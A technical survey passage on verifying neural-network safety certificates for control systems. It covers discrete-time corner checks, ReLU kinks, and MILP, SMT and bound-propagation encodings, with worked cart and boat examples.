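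Enlarging the system slightly changes the safety problem. The original boat could change its heading instantly, but the new one takes time to turn, so its safety also depends on its current heading. A certificate for the new boat also covers the original, which can follow the same path, but some states may be safe only for the original. The new model is often more accurate for real vehicles.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, model two cars in a narrow passage this way. Each car's steering angle, up to 0.3π radians in either direction, is a state, and its steering rate, up to 3π radians per second, is an input. The wheels can swing from one extreme to the other in 0.2 seconds, so the model loses little compared with instant steering. It adds one state variable per car, which raises the total from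 eight to ten.

Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems*, go further and add a control plan to the state. A list of parameters describes the control over a coming period, and one more variable tracks the position in the plan. The new inputs are the rates at which these quantities change, so the enlarged system is affine in its inputs whatever the original dynamics. If the original system has n states and the plan has d parameters, the enlarged system has n + d + 1 states. For the boat, a heading plan with five breakpoints would increase the number of states from two to eight.

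They aim to run a controller, and the affine form lets it choose its inputs by convex optimisation at each moment. They prove safety by construction from a known backup controller, so they do not need to search for counterexamples. Their certificate would be hard for a solver to handle, because its value is the lowest safety margin along a predicted trajectory, and each evaluation requires solving a differential equation.

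### When time moves in steps

In discrete time, corners can fail even for linear dynamics. Consider

x⁺ = x + u, |u| ≤ 1, V(x) = 0.3 − |x|,

where x⁺ is the next state and the system has to stay within 0.3 of zero. At x = 0, both corners send the system a full unit away, to a state with V = −0.7. With u = 0 it stays put and V remains 0.3. The corner check in fact rejects every state in the certified set, although the set is obviously invariant.

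The continuous-time condition uses the gradient of V, which is a fixed vector at each state. The discrete-time condition uses V(f(x, u)), so even if f is linear in u, the curve or peak of V comes between the control and the result. The shape of V determines which corners are enough. A convex function on a polytope has its maximum at a corner, and a concave one has its minimum there. If f is affine in the inputs and only one player acts, the results are:

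| Shape of V | Corners of the control set | Corners of the disturbance set |
|---|---|---|
| convex, as for staying out of a small region | exact | can be unsound |
| concave, as for staying inside a region | sound, incomplete | exact |
| neither, as for most networks | sound, incomplete | can be unsound |

Checking only the corners is unsound, for example, when V(x) = |x| − 0.3 and x⁺ = x + d with |d| ≤ 1. From x = 0.5, the corners d = 1 and d = −1 lead to 1.5 and −0.5, which are both safe, but d = −0.5 leads to 0, which is unsafe because V(0) = −0.3.

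The order of play also matters more than in continuous time, where additive inputs always satisfy the Isaacs condition. With a disturbance added, the first example becomes x⁺ = x + u + d with |d| ≤ 0.5. If the control is chosen first, the disturbance can always push the state at least 0.5 from zero, where V is −0.2 or less. If d is known first, the control can cancel it and keep V at 0.3. A query might list the controls −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and share one d among them. For every d and every x in the set, one of these controls brings the state within 0.25 of zero, so the solver reports a proof. That proof is wrong if the control must be chosen before d is known, and the query then needs a separate d for each control.

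Feng and colleagues use corner controls to train discrete-time value networks. For each input, their program computes V at the next state for the input's upper and lower limits and keeps the better one. This takes two evaluations per input and no gradient of V. They acknowledge that the optimal control can lie in the interior, and that choosing both players' inputs this way breaks the usual order of play in strict discrete time. Without a disturbance, restricting the control to corners is conservative because it can only lower the value, but restricting a disturbance to corners can make the value too high, as in the example with |x| − 0.3.

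They bound the loss for a single player by L_f·L_V·C_u·K, where L_f limits how much the next state changes per unit of control, L_V limits how steeply V changes, C_u is the greatest distance from an allowed control to the nearest corner, and K is the number of steps. In the example with V = 0.3 − |x|, L_f, L_V and C_u are all 1, so the one-step bound is 1, which equals the actual loss from 0.3 to −0.7. Feng and colleagues compare this situation to walking along a knife-edge ridge, where any full-strength step leads over the edge.

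Shorter steps help much more than this bound implies. With x⁺ = x + hu, L_f falls to h, but a fixed horizon T needs T/h steps, so the bound stays at T. Yet a controller that alternates between −1 and 1 keeps the state within h of zero and loses only h. When h is at most 0.3, the corner check accepts every state in the set. Feng and colleagues prove more generally, for one player, that rapid switching between corners can approximate any interior control, with a trajectory error that shrinks to zero at least as fast as the square root of the step size.

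In practice, very short steps make training harder. On the narrow passage, with a horizon of 8 seconds, the learned controller succeeded in 99.7% of runs with a step of 0.05 seconds, but in only 82% with 0.025 seconds and 79% with 0.3 seconds. Feng and colleagues explain that with a short step, errors can accumulate over more steps, and the differences in V are small compared with the network's own errors. They also offer a variant that tests the midpoint of each input's range as well as its limits. In the example, this adds u = 0, the only input missing from the check.

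Checking only the corner points is exact in discrete time if V at the next state always rises, or always falls, as the control increases. *GUARDIAN* assumes this for its single control near the boundary of the safe set, and its safety proof depends on it. In effect, the assumption is that the strongest safe action never overshoots. This is plausible for the taxiing aircraft because its heading changes by at most about 0.022 radians per 0.1-second step, including disturbance, and the runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A verifier could test the assumption region by region and check a single endpoint of the control range wherever it holds.

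When corner points are not enough, the query needs a list of controls or a fixed policy. A list makes the query larger, because each control leads to a different next state and so adds another copy of the value network. With a 64-neuron network, the query contains 384 neurons for five controls and 128 for a fixed policy. In continuous time, all the controls share one gradient, so an extra corner adds only one inequality.

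Error bounds have a similar weakness. Solanki and colleagues (2026) offer a discrete-time alternative to the residual of the differential equation. It compares the learned cost W with the minimum, over control inputs, of the one-step cost plus the discounted W at the next state. They note that the endpoint rule from the continuous-time equation gives only a candidate minimiser for this one-step problem, and they assume that the true minimiser has a known formula.

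If the candidate is used anyway, its objective value is at least the true minimum, so a small residual shows only that the true W is not much higher than the learned one. The true W could be much lower, and low values mean that the system can reach the target, so a dangerous state could be classified as safe. The discrete-time method is demanding even with the correct minimiser, because with the paper's time step of 0.05 and discount rate of 1, a residual of ς guarantees only that the error in W is at most 20.5ς. None of this affects the paper's certified run, which used the continuous-time residual.

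### One control for several gradients

ReLU networks cause a problem even with control-affine dynamics, because several linear pieces meet at a kink and the check on each piece can pass with a different control. Zhang and colleagues give the example V = 1 − |x1| − |x2| with x1' = x1 + u and x2' = −x1 + 5x2. At the boundary point (0, 1), the gradient on the right, (−1, −1), requires u ≤ −5, while the gradient on the left, (1, −1), requires u ≥ 5. Each piece passes on its own, even with the limit |u| ≤ 5, but no control satisfies both inequalities. The set is unsafe, since x2 grows wherever x2 > 0.2 and |x1| ≤ 1, so the state leaves under any control. Checking the pieces separately is therefore unsound. A simple sufficient repair is to require one control that satisfies the inequality for every gradient at the kink. The exact condition is weaker and requires one control that keeps the state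 in at least one of the pieces without lowering V there. It also fails at (0, 1), because staying in the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, which conflicts with u ≤ −5, and the left-hand piece fails by symmetry. Many kinks are harmless. In a network that Zhang and colleagues trained for the same system, four pieces meet at one boundary point, but the coefficients of u are all negative, so a sufficiently negative u works for all four. A fixed continuous policy avoids the conflict, because an inequality that holds inside each piece also holds, by continuity, at its edges.

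## What each kind of solver accepts

The encodings so far produce inequalities in the state, the disturbance and the gradient of V, but a programmer still has to write them in a form that a particular solver can read. The cart example with both players is small enough to write out for four kinds of solver.

Take the network

V = 1 − x1 − 3·max(0, x2 + 0.1)

on positions from −6 to 1 and speeds from −2 to 2. With α = 0, a counterexample is a state with V ≥ 0 and

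H = x2·p1 + 0.75|p2| < 0,

where p1 and p2 are the derivatives of V with respect to position and speed. At speeds above −0.1, p1 = −1 and p2 = −3, so H = 2.25 − x2, which is at least 0.25. At speeds below −0.1, p2 = 0 and H = −x2, which is at least 0.1. No counterexample exists, so every solver should be able to report a proof. (The faces of the box need their own queries.) The kink sits at −0.1 and not at 0 because of the solvers' tolerances.

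### MILP: linear inequalities and binary variables

For MILP, let y be the neuron's output and β the binary variable that records whether it is on. With the four inequalities per neuron that Yang and colleagues use, the query is to find x1, x2, y and β such that

1 − x1 − 3y ≥ 0,

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x2 + 0.1, y ≤ 2.1β, y ≤ x2 + 0.1 + 1.9(1 − β),

−x2 + 2.25β ≤ 0.

The last line encodes H ≤ 0, because p2 = −3β. If β = 1, this constraint requires a speed of at least 2.25, which is outside the box. If β = 0, the neuron is off, so x2 ≤ −0.1, but the constraint requires x2 ≥ 0. Neither case has a solution, so the certificate passes.

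Here the sign of p2 is known, so the absolute value disappears. When it isn't known, the control's absolute values need only an extra continuous variable each, while the disturbance's need a binary variable too. Suppose the disturbance acts on the position and contributes −s|p1|, and |p1| never exceeds P. The program replaces |p1| with a variable t and adds a binary σ with

t ≤ p1 + 2P(1 − σ), t ≤ −p1 + 2Pσ.

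t is at most p1 when σ = 1 and at most −p1 when σ = 0. The solver maximizes t, which gives |p1|.

The product x2·p1 is a bigger obstacle. In this network p1 is always −1, so the product is linear. If the neuron were max(0, x2 + 0.5x1), p1 would depend on β, and x2·p1 would contain x2β, a product of two unknowns. Because β is 0 or 1, the program can replace x2β with a new variable q and require

−2β ≤ q ≤ 2β, x2 − 2(1 − β) ≤ q ≤ x2 + 2(1 − β).

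These force q = x2 when the neuron is on and q = 0 when it is off, so the encoding stays exact.

For deeper networks, it helps to compute ∇V·f directly, without first computing the gradient. This quantity is the rate at which the network's output changes when its input moves with velocity f. The cart's drift velocity, (x2, 0), is linear in the state. The program can pass this velocity through the network layer by layer, where each weight matrix acts on it linearly and each neuron multiplies the result by its β. Every product then pairs a binary variable with a bounded quantity. Two layers of 32 neurons need 64 products for the drift. The direction (0, 1), in which both inputs act, needs only 32 more, because the first layer multiplies β only by constants in that case.

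The MILP encoding works as long as the dynamics are piecewise linear. A pendulum's dynamics contain sin x1, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. For the same reason, MILP can't exactly encode value networks with sine neurons, like the one in CARe. Yang and colleagues avoid the gradient by working in discrete time and replace curved dynamics with ReLU networks.

### SMT: almost any formula, up to a tolerance

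An SMT solver for real arithmetic accepts the query with little change:

V ≥ 0, and x2·p1 + 0.75p2 < 0, and x2·p1 − 0.75p2 < 0.

The two rate inequalities together mean H < 0, since 0.75|p2| is the larger of 0.75p2 and −0.75p2. The ReLU neuron splits the formula into two cases joined by "or":

(x2 ≥ −0.1 and 2.25 − x2 < 0) or (x2 ≤ −0.1 and −x2 < 0).

A sine neuron needs no cases, because the derivative of sin(w·x + b) is w·cos(w·x + b) everywhere. But the formula is longer, since with 16 sine neurons, V contains 16 sines and each of its derivatives contains 16 cosines.

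Cases joined by "or" can run as separate queries in parallel. Solanki and colleagues do this in CARe and stop the rest as soon as one query returns a counterexample.

No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made the problem solvable by relaxing it. Their solver receives a formula and a tolerance δ, and returns one of two answers:

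- "unsat": the formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution if each of its inequalities may be off by up to δ.

When a query has no solution but its δ-relaxed version does, a δ-complete solver may return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". For the cart, "unsat" means that no state has V ≥ 0 and H < 0, which is what the proof requires. "δ-sat" means only that some state has V ≥ −δ and H < δ. That state may not violate the original condition, so the programmer should evaluate V and H there before retraining the network.

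With the relaxation, checking finitely many points is enough to show either that the original formula has no solution or that the relaxed formula has one, provided that every variable has a bounded range. Gao and colleagues prove this with a grid so fine that every function in the formula changes by less than δ/4 between a point and its nearest grid point. They compute each function on the grid to within δ/8. If the formula requires f = 0, a true solution gives a computed value below 3δ/8 in magnitude at the nearest grid point. Conversely, if the computed value at a grid point is that small, the true value there is below δ/2 in magnitude, so the point solves the relaxed formula.

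The grid would be far too large in practice, so dReal uses a loop called branch-and-prune. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes it for a single equation. The solver takes a box of states and removes parts that cannot contain a solution. For example, if positions range from −1 to 1, V ≥ 0 is impossible at speeds above 0.57, so the solver can remove all higher speeds. When it cannot remove any more, it halves the box and continues with each half. It returns "δ-sat" if the functions satisfy the relaxed formula throughout a remaining box, and "unsat" if no boxes remain. The removal step never discards a true solution, so "unsat" proves that none exists.

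### Bound propagation: one graph and many boxes

Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN represents a query. The programmer writes the whole calculation as a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and ReLU. For the cart, the graph computes V, then its derivatives, and then

R = x2·p1 + max(p2, −p2) + d·p2,

where the maximum covers the two corners of the control set. To obtain the derivatives, the software adds a "gradient node" for each operation, following the chain rule. It can then bound the derivatives in the same way as V.

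The disturbance becomes a third input, so the verifier searches a box in x1, x2 and d. The safety condition is an implication: if V ≥ 0, then R > 0. The verifier has no "if", so the programmer writes

R > 0 or V < 0

and asks for a proof over the whole box.

When d is an input alongside x, the verifier fixes both before the graph picks the better control, which changes the order of play. A passed check then proves only that each disturbance has a control that works against it. For control-affine dynamics this is equivalent to the safety condition, but for the rate (u − d)² the verifier would certify a false claim. A safer graph takes the minimum over the disturbance's corners for each control, then the maximum over controls. It needs no input for d, but it is exact only if the worst disturbance is always at a corner.

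Disturbance sets with curved edges fit into the same scheme. In a discrete-time stability problem, Li and colleagues use a fixed policy and an energy V that should stay below a level ρ. The disturbance w must satisfy ψ(w) ≤ ν, where ψ could be the squared length of w. For every x and w in a box, the verifier checks that at least one of these holds:

- the next state is in the box and its energy is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w);
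- V(x) > ρ;
- ψ(w) > ν.

The third alternative exempts the parts of the box that lie outside the disturbance set. If ν is at most κρ, the energy cannot exceed ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ. For instance, with ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, each disturbance may add at most 0.1 to the energy.

To bound the graph's output, the verifier replaces each curved operation with straight lines or planes below and above it. A product like x2·p1 gets two planes below and two above, called the McCormick bounds. If x2 lies between 1 and 2 and p1 between −1.2 and −0.8, the higher of the two lower planes is at most 0.1 below the product at any point. Halving both ranges reduces this maximum error to 0.025. Linear bounds also preserve dependencies between quantities. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 1, while linear bounds give zero.

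If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the box. On the cart, H doesn't depend on the position, so only the speed range matters. (With the worst d, R equals H.) Suppose the verifier knows only that β is between 0 and 1 wherever the kink lies inside the range:

1. From 0 to 2, the neuron is on and H is at least 0.25, so this half passes.
2. From −2 to 0, the kink is inside the range, and the lower bound on H is 0. This isn't positive, so the verifier splits again.
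3. The range from −2 to −1 passes, and the rest needs another split. After six splits in all, seven ranges cover the domain and all of them pass.

Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. To choose which dimension to split, the verifier can multiply each input's range by the size of the bound's slope in that direction. If the slopes are −1 for a speed range of 4 and −3 for a disturbance range of 0.5, the products are 4 and 1.5, so it halves the speed range. Before splitting, the software searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and tries to prove the condition over the whole box in one pass. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

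Two extensions matter for value networks. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) splits the ranges of quantities inside the network as well as its inputs. Sine has no obvious splitting point like ReLU's at zero, so the program computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, this raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. Most of the tests concern small changes to a classifier's input, which are easier to verify than a whole state space. The second extension, Clip-and-Verify, is new in the version of α,β-CROWN entered in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It cuts away the part of a box that cannot contain a counterexample, much as dReal does, and tightens the bounds inside the network.

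Researchers disagree about when bound propagation beats MILP. Yang and colleagues chose MILP because certificate networks are small and have few inputs, and they cite a 2021 paper as evidence that the advanced verifiers do worse on such problems. Li and colleagues argue that MILP scales poorly because it makes little use of GPUs. The 2021 evidence is old for a field that has changed this quickly, and it doesn't cover gradients or curved dynamics, where MILP needs approximations. For smooth networks, the practical choice is between bound propagation and SMT. Vertovec and colleagues found that bound propagation outperforms SMT-based tools on these networks and scales to much larger ones. They tested barrier functions and left certificates for reachability and avoidance to future work.

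### Solvers that keep the quantifiers

A solver that accepts "for every u" would not need corner points or multipliers. Such solvers are possible in theory, even for networks with sines. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) proves that an algorithm can take any formula with bounded quantifiers and report either that the formula is true or that a version strengthened by δ is false. Such formulas include the full safety condition, "for every x, some u, every d". An answer of "true" is exact, so it proves the condition. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical program.

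For polynomials, quantifier elimination produces an equivalent formula without the quantifier. For the cart, it would turn "some u between −1 and 1 makes x2·p1 + u·p2 − 0.25|p2| nonnegative" into x2·p1 + 0.75|p2| ≥ 0, the same formula that the corner points give. But its doubly exponential running time rules it out for neural networks.

Kong and colleagues added one level of quantifiers to dReal. Their procedure solves problems of the form "some x, for every y". The search for a counterexample has three levels, "some x, for every u, some d", which is one too many. For control-affine dynamics, however, all controls can share one d, so the query becomes

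some x and d, such that for every u: V(x) ≥ 0 and m(x, u, d) < 0.

The procedure starts with a box of states and disturbances and looks for a control that works somewhere in it. It then removes every point where that control works, since such a point cannot be a counterexample. On the cart, full braking works at every point, so a single control empties the box and completes the proof. A weaker control, such as u = −0.1, would remove less, so the solver improves each control by local optimisation before using it. In 24 test problems from global optimisation, this step saved time on 21 and made the solver 250 times faster on one of them.

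The search for a control also has a tolerance, so the solver may return a control with m = −0.0005 and treat m as nonnegative. That control doesn't work and removes no points, so the procedure could stop and report a counterexample that isn't even approximately right. Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring m ≥ ε and solving with a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. Any control they find then has m of at least ε − δ′, which is positive. If they find none, every control has m < ε, so with ε < δ the remaining points are counterexamples up to δ. In their experiments, δ′ is 0.98δ and ε is 0.99δ.

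They also used the procedure to find certificates by searching for coefficients of V that satisfy the conditions for every state. For a damped pendulum with two state variables, it found the three coefficients of a quadratic Lyapunov function in 44 seconds. For a system whose stiffness varies with time, it took 27 seconds. Neither system has a control or a disturbance.

When the unknown is the certificate, the useful answer is "δ-sat", which is only approximate. The pendulum query allows for this by requiring values beyond ±0.5 instead of 0, with δ = 0.05, so the function is valid even if every inequality is off by δ. The other query has no such margin, so the run alone doesn't prove its function valid. (A direct calculation shows that it is.)

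The program in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) finds the best control for the state at the centre of a box, then checks whether that control works in the whole box. If it doesn't, the program splits the box. To account for the disturbance without making it a variable, the program checks that V at the undisturbed next state exceeds its required value by at least L·w, where L is the steepest slope of V in the certified set and w is the size of the largest disturbance.

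In the example x⁺ = x + u + d with V = 0.3 − |x| and |d| ≤ 0.1, checking only corner controls fails, but splitting the state box and choosing a control at each centre works. V has slope ±1, so the disturbance can lower it by up to 0.1. To keep V nonnegative, V(x + u) must be at least 0.1, which means |x + u| ≤ 0.2. In the box from −0.3 to 0.3, the control chosen at the centre is u = 0, which fails near both ends. After one split, the centres are −0.15 and 0.15, and their controls, 0.15 and −0.15, work throughout their boxes, which completes the proof without using a corner control.

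The program can reject a valid function, because its slope bound is conservative and it stops splitting boxes at a minimum size, but it never accepts an invalid one. In a test with two state variables, two controls and disturbances of up to 0.04, the final V peaks at about 1.09 and its steepest slope in the certified set is about 2.7. The margin is therefore about 0.11, a tenth of the peak. Training and verification together took about 8 minutes on a laptop.

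A second test, a pole on a cart, took about 12 minutes. It has four state variables and no disturbance. The safety limit and V involve only the pole's angle and angular speed, neither of which depends on the cart's position or velocity, so the problem is effectively two-dimensional. Shakhesi and colleagues say verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They chose quadratic functions over networks to keep the controller fast at run time.

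Polynomial optimisation removes the quantifiers in a different way. Kang and colleagues replace the choices of u and d with their optimality conditions, which leaves a single minimisation. For the cart with the polynomial V = 1 − x1 − x2², it reads

minimise x2·p1 + u·p2 − 0.25z

subject to V = 0, z² = p2², p2 = 2ζu, ζ ≥ 0, u² ≤ 1 and ζ(u² − 1) = 0.

The minimisation itself pushes z up to |p2|. The problem isn't convex, but solving a convex relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum. A nonnegative lower bound proves the certificate. In favourable cases, a rank test shows that the bound is exact, and the program can then extract the worst state. If the minimum is negative, that state is a counterexample.

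At the order Kang and colleagues use for verification, the relaxation works with a matrix that has one row for each product of up to four variables. The cart has five variables, counting u, ζ and z, so its matrix has 126 rows. A system with six states and two controls would need 1,365 rows, and one with twelve states and four controls would need 12,650. Kang and colleagues' example is an oscillator with two states, one control and one disturbance, and they give no running times.

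| Work | Problem | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | find a Lyapunov function for a pendulum | 3 coefficients, 2 states | 44 s |
| Kong and colleagues | the same for a time-varying system | 3 coefficients, 2 states, time | 27 s |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | find a barrier function, with disturbance | 2 states, 2 controls | about 8 min |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | the same for a pole on a cart, no disturbance | 4 states, 1 control | about 12 min |
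| Kang and colleagues | verify and find barrier functions, with disturbance | 2 states, 1 control | not reported |

In all five rows, V is a quadratic polynomial with at most six coefficients. Keeping the quantifiers is most attractive when corner points fail and the certificate is this simple.

### Strict inequalities, tolerances and margins

The safety condition holds when H = 0, so a counterexample needs H < 0. MILP solvers can only search for H ≤ 0, and α,β-CROWN can only prove H > 0. dReal hardly distinguishes H < 0 from H ≤ 0, because its tolerance δ turns both into roughly H ≤ δ. The difference between strict and non-strict inequalities matters whenever H is exactly zero somewhere in the certified set.

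Moving the kink in the cart's network from −0.1 to 0 gives V = 1 − x1 − 3·max(0, x2), which is still a valid certificate. But for a cart at rest, the piece for negative speeds gives H = −x2 = 0. The MILP query now has a solution with β = 0 and x2 = 0, so the solver returns a stationary cart as a counterexample. dReal may return a similar state. α,β-CROWN keeps splitting because every range that ends at zero speed has a lower bound of exactly zero. Increasing the slope from 3 to 30 wouldn't help, because the slope doesn't affect this piece.

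Moving the kink back to −0.1 makes H at least 0.1 everywhere, but a cart at rest then counts as safe only if it is at least 0.3 units from the wall.

The next table compares three versions of the network, V = 1 − x1 − c·max(0, x2 − k), under four versions of the query:

| c and k | Lowest H | H < 0, exact | H ≤ 0, exact | H < 0, tolerance 0.001 | H ≤ −0.01, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −0.1 | 0.1 | proof | proof | proof | proof |
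| 8/3 and 0 | 0 | proof | false alarm | possible false alarm | proof |
| 2.66 and 0 | −0.005 | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample | false proof |

The last column shows a tempting mistake. A programmer who is tired of false alarms might search only for clear violations, H ≤ −0.01. This accepts the valid network in the second row, but also the invalid one in the third. A margin is sound only if it makes the condition harder to pass. (With a positive α, moving the wall can compensate for a small shortfall.)

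The tolerance also applies to V ≥ 0, so dReal may return a state just outside the certified set, where V is slightly negative and the safety condition does not require H to be positive. To guarantee "unsat", H has to be at least δ wherever V ≥ −δ.

Kang and colleagues first tried circular safe sets, V = θ − x1² − x2², for their oscillator, but these left no margin in the safety condition. Where the circle crosses the line x2 = 0, the gradient points along x1, and x1 changes at the rate x2, which is zero there. V's rate of change is therefore zero at these points whatever the control does, just as for the cart at rest. Without the disturbance, the best possible minimum is exactly 0, but the computed values ranged from −0.0000078 to +0.0000088. If the signs of these values are taken literally, rounding error decides whether the certificate passes. With the disturbance included, Kang and colleagues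 switched to tilted ellipses, whose gradient at x2 = 0 has a component that the control can influence. The guaranteed minimum rose to 0.24, and to 1.06 with a finer approximation, both far larger than any numerical error.

Designers can also write the margin into the condition. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) does this for certificates that, with the signs converted, are the minimum of several linear functions. It requires V to be at least ε, instead of 0, at every starting state. The minimum is at least ε only when every function is, so the verifier solves one linear program per function and needs no binary variables.

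The required margin depends on the solver. A MILP solver typically accepts β = 0.00001 as zero. If the bound on a neuron's output is 1,000, the inequality y ≤ 1,000β then allows an output of 0.01 from a neuron that should be off, which can produce false alarms unless the margin is large enough to cover the error. Tighter bounds on each neuron reduce this error. Rounding errors are more dangerous because they can also hide a true counterexample. dReal's interval arithmetic rounds outward to prevent this, but MILP solvers and GPU verifiers normally use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs are convincing only if the margin is much larger than the accumulated rounding error.
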